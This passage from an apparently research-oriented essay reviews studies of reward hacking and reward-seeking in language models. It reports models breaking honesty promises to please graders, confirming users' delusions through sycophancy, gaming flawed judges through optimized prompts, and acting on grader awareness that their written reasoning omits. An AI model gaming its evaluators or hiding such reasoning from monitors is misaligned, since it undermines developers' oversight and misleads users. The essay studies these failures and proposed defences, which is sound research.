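Kimi and GPT-OSS both become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on examples of bad behaviour, so neither is immune. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks rather than a general disposition. They also suspect that documents about reward hacking lead a model to treat it as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. They acknowledge that their training may have been too weak.

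The kind of task may matter too. Taylor and colleagues found no wider misalignment when they trained GPT-4.1 only on the coding examples, which fits the result for Kimi and GPT-OSS. But the Anthropic experiment also used coding tasks, so the kind of task can't be the whole explanation. Reward hacking in training sometimes leads to much worse behaviour, and nobody can yet reliably predict when.

### Learning what the grader wants

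A model can also generalize from an exploit to a broader interest in pleasing whatever scores it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model that decides against faking its test results because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking. It might cheat if it expected a careless grader or none.

Ordinary tests cannot easily detect reward-seeking, because a model that seeks its grader's approval usually acts the same way as one that follows its developers' intent. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 on different synthetic documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while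 OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

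For most of their comparisons, Højmark and colleagues express such gaps in log-odds, because percentages have little room to move near 0 and 100:

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

On this scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before seeing any documents, so most of the change came from the copy that believed honesty was rewarded. Its honesty seems to have depended on what it believed would score well.

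The same trend appeared for choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. In a separate test, training gpt-oss-120b to hack raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. This suggests learning to hack can make a model more responsive to graders in general.

These o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so the numbers don't describe the model OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it.

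*Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests why varied training might favour reward-seeking. A trick that works in one environment earns no reward in the others, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough. Højmark and colleagues expect more reward-seeking as training grows, for much the same reason. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test such arguments.

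Traits can also become more common without earning any reward themselves. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. When nothing but selection changes a trait, the equation reduces to

change in average trait = covariance of trait and selection weight / average selection weight

Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident, and 60% of these pass a test compared with 40% of the others. If selection weights answers by how often they pass, the covariance between confidence and weight is 0.05 and the average weight is 0.5. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives a rise of 0.1 in the share of confident answers, from 50% to 60%, even if confidence did nothing to help them pass. In experiments with GRPO, estimates from Soubki and colleagues' version of the equation closely tracked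 the measured changes.

Hitchhiking, in which unhelpful content survives because it accompanies helpful content, should also occur in prompt search, because the search keeps or discards each prompt as a whole. The answer key in Lumer and colleagues' research prompts looks like an example, since it apparently didn't raise the score but was in the same prompt as useful rules.

### Spread from an optimized prompt

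Unlike training, prompt search does not change the model's weights, so it cannot spread gaming through them to other tasks. If a developer removes the prompt, the model behaves as it did before. A gamed prompt for reviewing contracts has no effect on the same model when it writes code without that prompt.

A gamed prompt could still cause other kinds of misbehaviour while it is in use. The poisoned-feedback experiments by Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues come closest to testing this. Prompts that the optimizer wrote for one batch of harmful requests also produced harmful answers to others, but the requests were all of the same general kind. A closer parallel to the training experiments would be to evolve prompts with GEPA against a flawed reward and then test the prompted model for sabotage or resistance to shutdown. The prompt-search experiments by Biddulph and Carroll, Wahi, and Lumer and colleagues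 neither showed anything comparable nor ruled it out.

Gaming may spread less from prompt search than from training. A search usually covers one task, so a general strategy of pleasing graders has little advantage over a specific trick. The model is also following instructions when it uses an exploit written into the prompt. In the Anthropic experiment, inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents hacking as acceptable, was one measure that reduced wider misalignment. Højmark and colleagues suggest that it helps by narrowing the gap between what developers ask for and what training rewards, although it doesn't always prevent bad generalization. An exploit in an optimized prompt may be similarly contained, though this is only an analogy, since inoculation prompting affects what a model learns during training.

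Some optimized prompts also contain more general instructions. The Targeted Sycophancy prompt that Biddulph and Carroll publish begins with an instruction to "maximize reward". A model might follow that instruction on inputs where the specific exploit is useless.

### Reading the exploit

GEPA stores what it learns as text, so a person should be able to read any exploit the search has added. Biddulph and Carroll tested this by comparing prompted and trained models across a range of hacking rates. They checked whether the prompted models' prompts described the hack and whether the trained models' written reasoning mentioned it. In all three environments, prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hack in a significant majority of cases, while trained models that hacked at similar rates mentioned it less consistently.

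In Targeted Sycophancy, for example, the trained models only sometimes admitted in their reasoning that they did not believe the user's delusion. They very rarely mentioned treating trusting and sceptical users differently, though the optimized prompt stated this rule explicitly.

The comparison somewhat favours prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose environments where a model can hack without reasoning about it first. Coding exploits usually take planning, which makes them easier to see. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, although Yudelson and Ivanov saw no transcript in which Kimi wrote that it would cheat.

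Even in coding, a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal every case. In Højmark and colleagues' tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so some transcripts contained such actions without any written reasoning about graders. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader that the model never mentioned.

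A model's reasoning appears one task at a time, so a monitor may never see what the model would do on a rare input. A prompt, by contrast, is a single document that someone can read before deployment.

Whether an optimized prompt reveals an exploit depends on where the exploit came from. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* notes that a prompt need not mention a hack that the model already performs without instructions. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often skipped the self-criticism it was supposed to write, even before any optimization. Skipping it protected the score, so GEPA did not have to add an instruction about it. Reading the prompt is therefore a less reliable way to find an exploit when a judge overrates something the model already does often, which is also when a short search can do the most damage.

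A plainly worded exploit can also look like good advice. The earlier instruction to mention a drug's side effects, for example, would seem harmless to anyone who didn't know how the judge graded.

Some optimized prompts are not in plain English. *Evil twins are not that evil* analyses algorithm-generated prompts that look unintelligible but have predictable effects. Their last token often makes sense and strongly influences the output, while much of the rest is hard to interpret. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely uninterpretable prompt from GEPA, and they don't expect one unless somebody trains the proposer to write that way. But they suggest using reinforcement learning to improve the proposer, so that prompt search can catch up with training. That could reward unreadable wording if it scores well.

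Biddulph and Carroll propose running a prompt search in a reinforcement learning environment before training, reading the resulting prompt, and fixing any flaws it reveals. For instance, the Targeted Sycophancy prompts often told the model to send sceptical users to mental health professionals, which matched a criterion in the reward that the answer should suggest talking to a human. A prompt with no visible exploits would not prove that the environment is safe to train in, because reinforcement learning may find exploits that GEPA misses.

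### Deleting the exploit

Once somebody has found an exploit in a prompt, they can delete it and keep the rest. Biddulph and Carroll call this sanitization and used a language model to do it. Sanitization generally lowered the proxy reward and the hacking rate and raised the true reward. In one Targeted Sycophancy example, the sanitized prompt no longer sorted users into sceptics and believers, but it kept the advice to say that there was no scientific evidence for the user's suspicion and to recommend therapy.

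The rise in true reward shows that the answers were worse with the exploit text than with the remaining instructions alone. It doesn't show that the search as a whole made the answers worse than they were with the original prompt, so it isn't by itself evidence of a strong Goodhart effect.

Sanitization occasionally left behind text that still caused some hacking:

- In the multiple-choice environment, some hints took the form of a fake grading script that contained a wrong answer. A line describing the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy that answer more often.
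- In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model confirm users' beliefs with pseudoscience.
- Examples of hacked answers could teach the exploit even when no instruction described it.

Hacking was still less frequent in these cases than with the full prompt. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful human reader could spot most such lines, which seems likely for the jargon and less certain for the logic engine. A developer can check the result by measuring the hacking rate again after the deletion. This was easy for the researchers because they had built the flaws themselves, but a developer who doesn't know what the judge overrates can't measure the hacking rate.

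Developers cannot selectively delete an exploit from trained weights in this way. Restoring an earlier checkpoint removes the exploit, but it also discards everything useful the model has learned since. The usual alternative is further training on cases where the flawed score conflicts with the developers' intentions. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may fail against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts the new grading also earns full reward. Training then does not penalize the reward-seeking, and may teach the model only what this particular grader rewards.

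Written instructions did not help much while training kept rewarding the hack. Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov added a prompt that condemned reward hacking in the strongest terms. Reward and hacking both dropped briefly, then recovered. The models never acknowledged the instruction in the transcripts the two researchers read. The effect of the guidance that Wei and colleagues gave their persuasion models faded similarly.

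Gaming learned in training can still be reduced. Wei and colleagues' penalty cut unacceptable strategies by more than half. In the Anthropic experiment, varied safety training and preventing the hacking both worked against the wider misalignment. But these remedies take another training run, whereas deleting a paragraph from a prompt takes a minute.

### When nobody reads the prompt

These advantages depend on somebody reading the prompt. If nobody does, an exploit in a shared prompt affects every input the system handles, and a search that runs continuously can add text faster than people review it. One of the harnesses Xia and colleagues tested had grown to about 8,500 words of procedures. A person can read that much in under an hour, but probably won't after every round.

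Reviewing each edit separately can also miss a gradual decline. Suppose a search accepts 20 edits, and each lowers true quality by half a percentage point while raising the proxy score. A careful developer compares every new version with the previous one, using an independent evaluator and a fresh set of 400 tasks for each version. With pass rates near 60%, the standard error of the difference is

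√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 400) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

No single edit would stand out, but the total loss is 10 points, or nearly three standard errors. The same test would probably reveal it if the developer compared the latest prompt with the original. Checking only the most recent change would wrongly suggest that the prompt had not got worse, even if the evaluator were unbiased.

Gaming could also spread between self-editing agents, because they may pass text to each other. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers how an ambitious goal that arises in one running copy of a model could reach others through persistent memory or shared context, so that it might need to arise only once. This is speculation about more capable systems, but an ordinary exploit could spread the same way. If one agent records in a shared memory that the grader accepts a certain phrase, every agent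 that reads the note can use the phrase without any change to its weights.

### From prompts into weights

A gamed prompt can also change weights indirectly, if a developer trains a model on the outputs it produced. Developers may do this on purpose, to get the benefit of a long prompt without paying to process it on every request. It can also happen by accident when they select high-scoring outputs from a system's logs for training, since a flawed judge will give higher scores to outputs that contain the exploit.

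In *School of Reward Hacks*, training other models to imitate GPT-4o's hacked answers changed how they behaved on new tasks, even when the examples were heavily diluted with normal conversations. Training on a log could therefore change a model's behaviour even if only a minority of the outputs in it are gamed. Taylor and colleagues mention training on the outputs of a model that has already learned to hack as one way such behaviour could spread.

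Later reinforcement learning could make the exploit more common, as it did in Lyu and colleagues' experiments after they planted empty answers in the fine-tuning data. A prompt search could supply such data without anyone intending it. It might use the judge's comments to find a rare exploit, make it common through one instruction, and fill the logs with examples. None of these experiments ran the whole sequence from prompt search to fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how often each step would succeed.

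Whether the exploit persists after fine-tuning probably depends on whether the developer keeps the optimized prompt in the training data. If the prompt stays next to each output, the model may learn to use the exploit only when told to, much as in inoculation prompting. If the developer removes the prompt so that the model learns to work without it, the model learns to produce the exploit unasked, and restoring the old prompt would no longer remove the exploit. A developer can test for this by running the fine-tuned model without the optimized prompt and checking whether the stock preamble, or whatever else the judge overrated, still appears.
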